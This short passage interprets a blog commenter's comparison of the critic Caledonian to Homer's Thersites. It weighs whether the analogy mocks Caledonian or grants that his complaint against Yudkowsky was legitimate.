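Homer calls Thersites the ugliest man at Troy and encourages his audience to despise him. If the commenter shared that view, the comparison implies that Caledonian merely insulted someone more productive. The remark that Yudkowsky should have been a theologian fits this reading, as does Caledonian's failure to define "rational" after demanding definitions from Yudkowsky.

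But Thersites is right about Agamemnon. Achilles makes the same accusation in the first book, and Agamemnon later admits that he was at fault. Homer gives Thersites no father or homeland, so many readers take him for a common soldier who is beaten for repeating what a prince had said. On this reading, Caledonian had a legitimate complaint, and Yudkowsky responded only to how he expressed it. The commenter did not choose between the two readings, and the quoted lines include both the mockery of Thersites and his grievance. The comparison is unfair to the blog's other readers, because Larry D'Anna and others answered Caledonian with arguments, while Odysseus gave Thersites only abuse and a beating.
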